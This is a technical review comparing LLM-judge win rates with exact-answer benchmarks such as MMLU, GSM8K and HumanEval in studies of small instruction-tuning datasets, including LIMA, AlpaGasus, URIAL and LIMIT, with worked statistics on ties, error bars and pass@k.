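# Judge win rates versus exact-answer benchmarks in studies of small instruction-tuning datasets

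## What do judge win rates and exact-answer benchmarks measure?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of a language model on general chat examples and another on worked mathematics problems. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the two copies' answers to school mathematics questions. GPT-4o usually preferred the chat-tuned copy, which got most of the questions wrong.

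Researchers have two main ways of scoring a dataset meant to turn a language model into an assistant. One uses a judge, which is a language model that picks the better of two responses or grades a single one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response to an opponent's. The other uses an exact-answer benchmark, a test that a program can mark against a known answer or by running code. Both are used in a debate that began in 2023, when several groups reported that about a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to make a good assistant. Most of that early evidence came from human or machine preferences. The same sort of datasets often rank differently on exact-answer benchmarks.

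### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of raw text, but has not yet been tuned. It can learn a great deal this way and still be a poor assistant. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after tuning on conversations, on a multiple-choice economics question. Both answered correctly, but when asked for three examples of the effect on daily life, LLaMA kept repeating its line about the money supply, while Vicuna explained interest rates, inflation and employment.

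Instruction tuning, which turned LLaMA into Vicuna, is supervised training on pairs of prompts and desired responses. Many papers call it supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) defines the loss as the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over the tokens of the desired response. Prompt tokens are excluded, and every response token carries the same weight, whether it belongs to a fact, a step of arithmetic or a polite opening. The loss alone therefore cannot show whether a model has learnt content or manner from its examples. The twelve datasets compared in that paper ranged from about 15,000 to 210,000 examples, while "small" in this literature means something like a thousand.

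Preference optimisation usually follows instruction tuning. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better one in each pair, and train the model to favour responses like it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one common method. Because this training uses much the same signal that a win rate measures, a high win rate is less surprising after it than after instruction tuning alone.

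### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The central claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*, a paper introducing a model tuned on 1,000 curated examples. "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining," they wrote, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". "Alignment" here just means making a model behave as an assistant. They reasoned that if the hypothesis is correct and alignment is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model.

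It helps to separate three claims in that passage:

- the origin claim, that capabilities come from pretraining;
- the style claim, that tuning changes mainly style and format;
- the sufficiency claim, that a small set of examples is enough.

Zhou and colleagues infer from the other two claims that a small dataset is enough, but that result would not prove those claims. A thousand examples might suffice because the base model already had the ability, or because the test mostly rewards style. If a thousand examples fall short, tuning may be teaching the model something new, or the model may need many examples before it uses an ability it already has (researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching).

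Raghavendra and colleagues also split the hypothesis into three parts, but they use stronger terms. In their version, pretraining supplies knowledge "entirely", and a small number of examples can "saturate" performance on a task. The original wording is "almost entirely", and it refers to tuning a model "sufficiently". The difference matters because an accuracy curve that is still climbing after a thousand examples refutes saturation, but whether those examples were sufficient depends on the model's intended use and how it was scored.

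Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" never had precise definitions, and they offer a formal version. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the weights:

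C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. The paper does not specify how short the program must be or how high it must score, because it finds no principled cut-off. Its definition of a task also includes a scoring function, which someone has to choose. That function could be a judge's verdict or an exact match, and a thousand examples might be enough under one and too few under the other.

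### How a judge produces a win rate

Details differ between studies, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. The evaluators fix a set of prompts, mostly open-ended requests with no single right answer.
2. The model under test and a named opponent each write a response to every prompt.
3. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, in random order or once in each order. Order matters: when Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it kept to its verdict after a swap in only 65% of cases.
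4. The judge names a winner, declares a tie, or states how strongly it prefers one side.
5. The evaluators combine the verdicts into one number.

People can take the judge's place without any other change. Zhou and colleagues used crowd workers first and then gave GPT-4 the same instructions.

The fifth step leaves room for choice, mostly over ties. With W wins and T ties on n prompts, the standard formula is

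win rate = (W + T/2) / n

Suppose a model wins 120 of 300 prompts, ties 90 and loses 90. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (120 + 45)/300, or 55%, and its opponent's is 45%. Some papers instead report how often a model was "equal or better", which gives this model 210/300, or 70%, and its opponent 60%, so both appear to be winning. This figure exceeds the win rate by half the share of ties, so the gap grows when a more cautious judge declares more ties.

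The abstract of *LIMA* combines wins and ties when it compares the model with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. It reports that LIMA's response was equivalent or better on 58% of prompts, while annotators preferred Bard's on the other 42%. The standard formula counts a tie as half a win, so LIMA's win rate was below 50% if more than 16% of prompts were ties. Zhou and colleagues say that people typically preferred Bard. If this means that Bard won more prompts than it lost, ties must have exceeded 16%.

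*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists properties that any win rate should have. A model should score 50% against itself, and swapping the model and its opponent should turn a score of x into 100 − x. The half-tie formula, which counts a tie as half a win, has both properties. The "equal or better" rate counts a tie as a full win, so it has neither when there are ties.

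Many of the judge scores in this field come from three public tests. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues observed in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) that many papers on tuning relied primarily or exclusively on these tests.

AlpacaEval compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline was originally OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In version 2.0 it is GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability of preferring the tested model's response, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A length-controlled variant estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

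MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 usually grades a model's answer in each of the 160 turns out of ten, and the model's score is the mean grade. This score comes from a judge but isn't a win rate, although a judge can also compare two models on MT-Bench.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 500 demanding prompts, selected from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models. The 2024 version compares each model's answers with GPT-4-0314's. For each prompt, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale, once in each order, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model converts these verdicts into a win rate. It gives each model a strength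 θ, chosen to fit all the pairwise results as closely as possible, and sets the probability that A beats B to 1/(1 + e^−(θA − θB)).

### Three ways of marking against a known answer

The simplest exact-answer benchmarks are multiple choice. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects from the humanities to medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Evaluators commonly show the model the question with its lettered options and count the letter it gives the highest next-token probability as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this method also works for base models that haven't been trained to hold a conversation. Other evaluators let the model write and then search its text for a letter. For example, the code in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) accepts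 the first character if it is a valid option and otherwise searches the lines from last to first.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find how many she sold altogether. The model writes out its working, and a program extracts the final number and marks the answer correct if it is 72. The program does not grade the working, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Writing out the steps still helps the model reach the right answer. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

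Evaluators usually test base models on GSM8K with few-shot prompting, which means they put solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights (zero-shot prompting includes no examples). Wang and colleagues used eight examples. The examples show the model what an answer should look like, so they provide some of the formatting that instruction tuning would otherwise have to teach.

HumanEval tests code by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 programming problems by hand, each with a function header, a description and on average 7.7 unit tests. A solution counts only if it passes all of them. Because a model can try again, the score comes as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, evaluators draw n samples per problem, count the c that pass, and compute

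pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no passing one. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The value of k therefore matters a good deal when comparing studies. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues built, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The HumanEval figures in *How Far Can Camels Go?* are pass@10, and one should not set them beside another study's pass@1.

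### Why one score cannot be subtracted from the other

Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, and the resulting model scored 58.1% on AlpacaEval and 15.0% on GSM8K. The AlpacaEval score is a win rate against text-davinci-003. It places the tuned model somewhat above text-davinci-003 on those instructions but doesn't measure whether either model's responses were good. The GSM8K score is the share of problems the model solved, about one in seven, and doesn't depend on how other models performed. The 43-point gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the judge overrated the model.

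A model's win rate depends on its opponent. LLaMA 13B tuned on the Alpaca dataset had a win rate of 21.9% against text-davinci-003, while Dubois and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model at 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. The second model is smaller, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but most of the drop surely reflects the much stronger opponent. Win rates and exact-answer benchmarks also have different reference points. A model that matches its opponent has a win rate of 50%, while guessing scores 25% on MMLU and practically nothing on GSM8K.

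"Divergence" can therefore sensibly mean either that the two scores rank datasets differently or that one score changes while the other hardly does. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a collection of worked reasoning examples, and it ranked above their Open Assistant model on GSM8K, with 40.0%, but below it on AlpacaEval, with only 6.0%. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, tuning LLaMA-13B on the 52,000 Alpaca examples raised its MT-Bench grade from 2.61 to 4.53 but its MMLU score only from 47.0% to 48.1%.

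Another way to compare rankings is to correlate them across models. Feuer and colleagues did this for eight leading models of 2024. They found a correlation of 0.94 between LiveBench and HELM, two collections of known-answer tests, 0.81 between Arena-Hard and the human votes of Chatbot Arena, and only 0.40 between HELM and Arena-Hard. The pattern is suggestive, but with only eight models, the usual approximation gives the correlation of 0.40 a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

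### How large a gap has to be

A different, equally good set of test questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. For right-or-wrong marking, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is largest at p = 0.5, where 300 prompts give √(0.25/300), or 2.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If one treats two models' scores on the same test as independent, the gap between them must exceed 1.96 × √2 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level.

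| Test | Questions | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval | Gap needed between two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | ±7.7 | 10.8 |
| LIMA's test prompts | 300 | 2.9 | ±5.7 | 8.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 6.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | ±2.7 | 3.8 |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.4 | ±0.8 | 1.2 |

All figures after the question counts are in percentage points. Alpaca's 1.1-point gain on MMLU is just below the threshold in the last column.

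A win rate already compares two models on the same prompts, so with 300 prompts it must differ from 50% by more than 5.7 points before one model can be said to beat the other. Ranking two datasets by their win rates against a common opponent requires a larger gap, above the 8-point threshold. Ties reduce the standard error slightly because they score half a point, which is closer to the average than a win or a loss. If a fifth of the 300 verdicts are ties, the standard error at a 50% win rate falls from 2.9 to 2.6 points.

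The thresholds in the last column are also higher than necessary, since two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, and a question-by-question comparison can account for this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that, for HumanEval at 50% accuracy, paired comparison reduces the detectable gap from 11 points to 8, and also averaging over many samples per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Readers who have only the published averages cannot do this and must use the higher threshold.

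Other sources of error have the opposite effect. Related questions, such as the two turns of an MT-Bench conversation, provide less information than independent ones, and Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) estimate that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Most evaluations still omit error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing them.

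These formulas describe the uncertainty of a score for one finished model, but a study of small datasets is meant to measure what a thousand examples do to a base model in general. A second training run on the same thousand examples with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model and score, and the formulas don't account for that variation. Wang counts training seeds among the sources of noise and warns that they can obscure the signal over a small number of training steps.

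## What evidence did LIMA and its successors offer?

The original case for the superficial alignment hypothesis rests on a single model, LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 by tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples. People often liked its answers at least as well as those of much more heavily tuned assistants. Zhou and colleagues reported no exact-answer benchmark scores for it.

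### The thousand examples

| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The authors' own | 200 | 334 |

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, with responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took top answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and excluded those that were under 1,200 characters, over 4,096, or written in the first person. They picked the Reddit stories by hand, and took one example from each of 50 tasks, such as summarisation, in an existing collection. When they wrote responses themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

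The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but more than half of the response text. If every response token counts equally in the loss, these long, orderly how-to guides had more influence on the model than all the other examples combined.

A second group of authors wrote 230 test prompts, and another 70 came from Reddit's r/AskReddit. The two groups had been in "significant contact", according to a footnote, and their prompts reflect some shared assumptions. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 test prompts closely and found that 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format.

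Zhou and colleagues also chose the final model by hand. They trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth by looking at its answers to 50 development prompts. Perplexity, the usual automatic guide, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and when it rises on text held out of training, the model is normally overfitting. Here perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, but so did the grades that ChatGPT gave the model's answers, so they trusted the answers over the perplexity. That is a sensible way to build a pleasant assistant, but it means that they selected LIMA partly for how its answers read, and another version might have been more accurate.

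### What the raters preferred

Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to an opponent's, without knowing which was which. Zhou and colleagues asked them to imagine having a super-intelligent assistant and to choose the answer that best satisfied their needs, or to mark neither as significantly better. GPT-4 then did the same task. The opponents' answers date from April 2023. All figures in the table below are percentages, and the two win rates count a tie as half a win.

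| Opponent | LIMA wins (people) | Ties (people) | LIMA loses (people) | Equal or preferred (people) | Win rate (people) | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 63.5 | 73.5 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 35.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 30.5 | 26.5 |

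LIMA's abstract gives only the "equal or preferred" figures for GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained with human feedback), which include ties and so look better than the win rates. With 300 prompts and this many ties, a 95% interval extends about five points either way. The human votes therefore don't establish whether LIMA was better than DaVinci003 or worse than Bard. They show that it lost to Claude and GPT-4 and beat Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by tuning the same base model on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

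GPT-4's judgments put the opponents in nearly the same order as the human judgments did, but all five of its win rates were further from 50%. In its comparisons, LIMA clearly beat DaVinci003 and clearly lost to Bard.

To measure agreement, Zhou and colleagues had raters judge a shared set of 50 pairs. Two raters scored a point for the same verdict and half a point if exactly one of them called a tie. Agreement was 82% among crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and the authors, and 78% between crowd workers and GPT-4. It was 78% among the authors and 79% between the authors and GPT-4. Random raters who called a fifth of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly would score 52%, so the raters agreed more than chance would produce, though 50 pairs are too few to rank them. According to the supplement to the published version, the team screened crowd workers and kept those with the highest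 agreement scores, which probably raised the figures.

The authors also graded 50 of LIMA's answers, each on its own. They found that 44 (88%) met the request, including 25 (50%) they called excellent. They then graded 20 answers to prompts unlike anything in the training data, and rated 45% excellent, 35% adequate and 20% failures. They did not grade any other model this way, and they don't mention checking the facts in the answers.

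### Diversity, quality and quantity

In several smaller experiments, Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of a dataset matter. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets, sampled five answers to each test prompt, and had ChatGPT grade the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 6.

LIMA first tested the effect of prompt diversity. A model tuned on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples averaged 3.83, against 3.49 for one tuned on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources differ in other ways too. To test quality, they tuned another model on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples, and it averaged 3.33. But the filters selected for length and style as well as votes, so the half-point gain from filtering can't be attributed to better content alone.

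The most influential experiment varied the number of training examples. Models trained on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples all received about the same grade. Zhou and colleagues concluded that quantity alone might not help, and that the diversity of prompts matters more.

This plateau is hard to interpret because the six grade descriptions in ChatGPT's instructions cover relevance, clarity, completeness and detail, but not accuracy. A response earns a 6 rather than a 5 by being better organised, with "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". A model's score could therefore level off after 2,000 examples whether the model was still getting more answers right with every doubling of the data or had stopped improving.

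LIMA also reports the effects of two very small additions to the training data. The first was six examples that specified the structure of the answer, included because the model struggled with such prompts. The model could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, although no training example was a marketing plan. The second was 30 extra examples of multi-turn dialogue, used to train a separate version. Over ten test conversations, the share of replies rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so they seem to have elicited an ability that the base model already had. This result is some of the best evidence in the paper for the origin claim, at least for conversation, although the researchers graded the replies themselves.

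### From preferences to knowledge

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the results "strongly suggest that almost all knowledge in large language models is learned during pretraining". They seem to reason, partly implicitly, that LIMA competes with assistants that had far more tuning, even though its 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, are too few to have taught it much about the world. On this reasoning, any knowledge in its answers must come from pretraining.

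The point about 750,000 tokens is hard to dispute. The comparison with other assistants is weaker support. Only Alpaca 65B has the same base model as LIMA. The other four opponents differ in both pretraining and tuning, so a win or loss against them can't be attributed to either one alone. Raters also chose the answer they would rather have received, and nobody measured how much knowledge the answers contained. The section on the hypothesis itself discusses whether such choices can support a claim about knowledge.

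The LIMA paper's five appendices also report no scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval or any similar benchmark, either for LIMA or for its base model. They contain training examples, the perplexity result, the annotation screen, ChatGPT's grading instructions and the experiment with structured answers.

### The objection that nobody tested accuracy

In *MetaAI*, a forum post subtitled "less is less for alignment", a critic called this omission "very unusual". The critic argued that users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write Python that meets the specification, and that standard benchmarks exist for such things. Human evaluation is also the most expensive kind of test, so cost can't explain why the cheaper benchmarks are missing.

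The critic's other main complaint was about ties. "Equivalent" in LIMA's abstract means only that a rater found neither answer significantly better. To remove the ties, the critic assumed that raters have normally distributed preferences and call a tie whenever their preference is weak. This gave LIMA win rates of 29% against GPT-4, 45% against Bard and 54% against DaVinci003. Counting each tie as half a win gives almost the same figures, so the complaint doesn't depend on these assumptions.

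Some commenters thought the critique went too far. One guessed that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, which may have leaked into training data or contain badly designed questions. They also pointed out that even a respectable loss to GPT-4 was meaningful because it was the best model available. This defence is fair, since Zhou and colleagues used human raters rather than relying on a model alone, chose strong opponents, and checked 50 answers individually. A model that produced fluent nonsense would probably not have met 88% of requests.

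Another commenter replied that MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, measure capability, which the tuning of the time was very unlikely to improve. That is a good reason not to expect a higher score from LIMA, but it doesn't explain why Zhou and colleagues reported no score. If tuning mainly changes style, LIMA should do about as well as base LLaMA and Alpaca 65B on a test of knowledge, at least when the format suits all three. Zhou and colleagues could have checked this prediction with little effort. Others, including Jha and colleagues (2023) in *LIMIT*, soon evaluated small datasets with both judges and exact-answer benchmarks.

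### AlpaGasus, which ran both kinds of test

LIMA, trained on 1,000 examples, beat Alpaca 65B, trained on 52,000, but many of Alpaca's examples were poor. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had written the responses, and some were wrong or empty. When asked to design a company logo, for example, it returned only a placeholder for "no output". In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5, and kept only the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored 4.5 or more.

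AlpaGasus then tuned LLaMA on the filtered set and on the full one, with the same training script. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers in both orders on 730 prompts from four prompt sets. It favoured the model tuned on filtered data on every prompt set, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three people also judged 160 pairs of answers from the larger models. By majority vote, the model tuned on filtered data won 63, tied 64 and lost 33, a win rate of 59% when ties count as half a win.

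Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also ran exact-answer benchmarks. Besides MMLU and HumanEval, they used BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and DROP, which tests reasoning about the contents of a paragraph. They included a random sample of 9,000 Alpaca examples as a control.

| Benchmark | 7B, filtered 9k | 7B, all 52k | 7B, random 9k | 13B, filtered 9k | 13B, all 52k | 13B, random 9k |
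|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 38.8 | 40.9 | 36.9 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| BBH | 33.8 | 33.0 | 31.9 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 38.6 |
| DROP | 26.0 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| HumanEval | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 15.2 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the filtered data beat the full dataset on three of the four benchmarks. All the gains are under one point, and those on HumanEval amount to less than one extra problem out of 164. On MMLU the filtered data scored 2.1 points lower with the smaller model and 1.8 lower with the larger. Both gaps exceed the 1.2 points needed for significance on the full test, so the clearest difference favours the full dataset, which the judge ranked lower.

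The random sample helps explain why. With both models, 9,000 filtered examples produced higher MMLU scores than 9,000 random ones, so better data did help. But the full dataset still scored highest, which suggests that the discarded examples were useful too, though the benefit may have come from extra training rather than their content. Chen and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed for each model size, so the models trained on 9,000 examples had less than a fifth as many training updates as those trained on the full dataset.

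GPT-4's judgments and the benchmark scores agreed more closely on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by people. GPT-4 preferred the 13-billion-parameter model tuned on the best 2,996 examples to the one tuned on all of them. The same model also scored higher on all four benchmarks, by 7.3 points on DROP and by less than a point on the other three. Neither experiment includes the base model's scores, so they don't show what tuning added.

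AlpaGasus is mixed evidence for the sufficiency claim. In the judge's comparisons, the model trained on 9,000 filtered examples beat the one trained on 52,000, but it also beat models trained on random subsets of 3,000 or 6,000 of those filtered examples. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, had seen no gain beyond 2,000 examples with their Stack Exchange data.

### URIAL, which did no tuning at all

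If tuning teaches only a manner of answering, a few examples in the prompt might have the same effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a method called URIAL. They gave a base model general instructions and three solved examples, about 1,000 tokens in total, and left its weights unchanged. Each example response opens politely, and the two that grant the request continue with a numbered list.

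GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT graded safety on another 200. With Mistral-7B as the base model, URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. With Llama-2-70B, it scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the official chat model, which had preference optimisation as well as instruction tuning. With the weaker Llama-2-7B, URIAL scored 4.33, slightly below the chat version's 4.47.

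Style made a large difference. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B plain examples without the instructions or the restyled responses, its average was only 3.18. Its factuality grade was 3.56, compared with 4.16 under URIAL. Yet URIAL's three examples are about renewable energy, questioning a suspect, and a friend who stole some money, so they supply almost no facts that the test prompts call for. Perhaps examples of how an assistant writes led the model to give more accurate answers, or perhaps GPT-4 graded answers as more factual because they were confident and well organised. Questions with known answers could have distinguished between these explanations.

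Lin and colleagues also collected evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B write answers and checked, at each token, which tokens the base model ranked highest given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings.

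This supports the style claim more directly than anything in *LIMA*, but the base model always continued from text the chat model had written, so it never had to plan an answer by itself. Counting tokens also treats them as equally important, although a single different digit in a worked arithmetic problem may be one token in a hundred and still make the final answer wrong.

The main text of Lin and colleagues' paper reports no exact-answer results for URIAL. GPT-4 rated the open models, including those using URIAL, as weak on coding and mathematics but able to match OpenAI's models in other categories. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning "may still be necessary" for coding and mathematics.

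## What happens when the same small dataset is scored both ways?

AlpaGasus compared a dataset with filtered subsets of it. Three other studies, from 2023 and 2024, compared datasets of different kinds. In each, the researchers tuned several copies of one base model and scored them with both a judge and exact-answer tests. All three studies found at least one pair of datasets that the two measurements ranked in opposite order.

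### Chat examples against benchmark-like examples

Jha and colleagues worked with MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from MosaicML with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They tuned one copy of each on LIMA's single-turn examples and another on a much larger dataset, Instruct-v1 (59,300 examples) for the smaller model and Instruct-v3 (56,200) for the larger. Answers in both Instruct datasets tend to be shorter than a paragraph. Instruct-v3 also has mathematics problems, database queries and questions about long passages of text. MosaicML built both datasets with benchmark scores in mind.

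Models tuned on LIMA and Instruct could differ because of the kind of data or the amount. To separate the two, Jha and colleagues also tuned copies of the models on random samples of the Instruct data, with 5,000 examples for the smaller model and 1,000 for the larger.

The exact-answer scores come from MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, a suite of 34 benchmarks that includes MMLU. It sorts them into five categories, such as world knowledge and reading comprehension, and averages the category scores. Because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, the suite rescales each accuracy:

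rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 30% on a four-option test therefore scores only 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%.

For the judge scores, each model wrote three answers to each of LIMA's 300 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared them with another model's answers, under instructions that did not allow ties. In the table below, the suite columns show rescaled scores out of 100, and the MMLU column shows plain accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of the LIMA-tuned copy of the same size.

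| Base model | Tuning data | Suite average | Reading comprehension | MMLU | Preferred to LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | none | 33.3 | 38.0 | 28.0 | – |
| MPT-7B | LIMA | 34.1 | 37.2 | 29.0 | – |
| MPT-7B | Instruct, 5,000 | 35.6 | 41.7 | 31.7 | 40.9 |
| MPT-7B | Instruct, all 59,300 | 36.0 | 43.4 | 31.6 | 45.3 |
| MPT-7B | LIMA + 5,000 Instruct | 34.9 | 40.7 | 30.8 | 65.1 |
| MPT-30B | none | 42.9 | 48.4 | 48.3 | – |
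| MPT-30B | LIMA | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.8 | – |
| MPT-30B | Instruct, 1,000 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 20.5 |
| MPT-30B | Instruct, all 56,200 | 46.1 | 60.2 | 50.2 | 39.3 |
| MPT-30B | LIMA + 1,000 Instruct | 45.2 | 51.2 | 48.5 | 46.7 |

With the larger model, GPT-4 preferred LIMA to the full Instruct dataset on 60.7% of prompts and to the 1,000-example sample on 79.5%, although both Instruct models had higher averages on the benchmark suite. The reversal was weaker with the smaller model. LIMA's 54.7% against the full dataset is within the 5.7-point margin of error around 50% for 300 prompts, though averaging over three answers narrows that margin a little.

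With the larger model, the benchmark gap comes entirely from reading comprehension. LIMA scored higher than the full Instruct dataset on world knowledge, commonsense reasoning and symbolic problem solving, and its average over the other four categories is 43.5, against 42.6 for Instruct. Jha and colleagues attribute the gap to the passages that accompany nearly a fifth of the examples in Instruct-v3, which gave it in-domain data for reading comprehension that LIMA lacked. With the smaller model, LIMA also trailed on world knowledge and symbolic problem solving, so reading comprehension explains only part of the gap there.

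The MMLU results are clearer evidence against LIMA. Tuning on LIMA lowered the larger model's score by 1.5 points, while tuning on the full Instruct dataset raised it by 1.9. Both changes exceed the 1.2 points needed for significance.

A model trained on 1,000 random Instruct examples matched the suite average of one trained on all 56,200. Jha and colleagues concluded that a dataset's composition matters and its size does not. That holds for the average, but the full-dataset model scored 2.1 points higher on MMLU, where the 1,000-example model did no better than the base model. Size also made a large difference to the judge's win rates. Against LIMA, the 1,000-example model won 20.5% of prompts and the full-dataset model won 39.3%, a difference far above the 8-point threshold. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, ChatGPT's grades stayed flat from 2,000 examples up.

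LIMA's test prompts resemble its training data, which could have given the LIMA models an advantage with the judge. Jha and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from the Instruct-v3 test set. GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models, so the resemblance does not fully explain its preference.

Jha and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of data. GPT-4 preferred the mixture to LIMA alone on 65.1% of prompts with the smaller model and on 46.7%, which is close to even, with the larger one. On the benchmark suite, the mixture recovered about half of the gap between LIMA and the Instruct sample at both sizes. They present this as good performance on both measurements. A developer who wants a single model might well agree, but the benchmark result is a compromise. On the Instruct prompts, GPT-4 preferred the larger model trained only on LIMA to the one trained on the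 mixture 66.9% of the time.

They trained only one model per dataset because repeating the runs would have been too expensive, so nobody knows how far a new random seed would move a suite average. This matters for gaps of two or three points. As a partial check, they swapped the two versions of Instruct between the model sizes and found the same pattern. They also chose when to stop training each model by its score on the Eval Gauntlet, the suite they then reported, which probably raised all the benchmark scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues had chosen LIMA's stopping point by reading its answers, which gave the original LIMA an advantage with judges that these copies lacked, but the copies still won.

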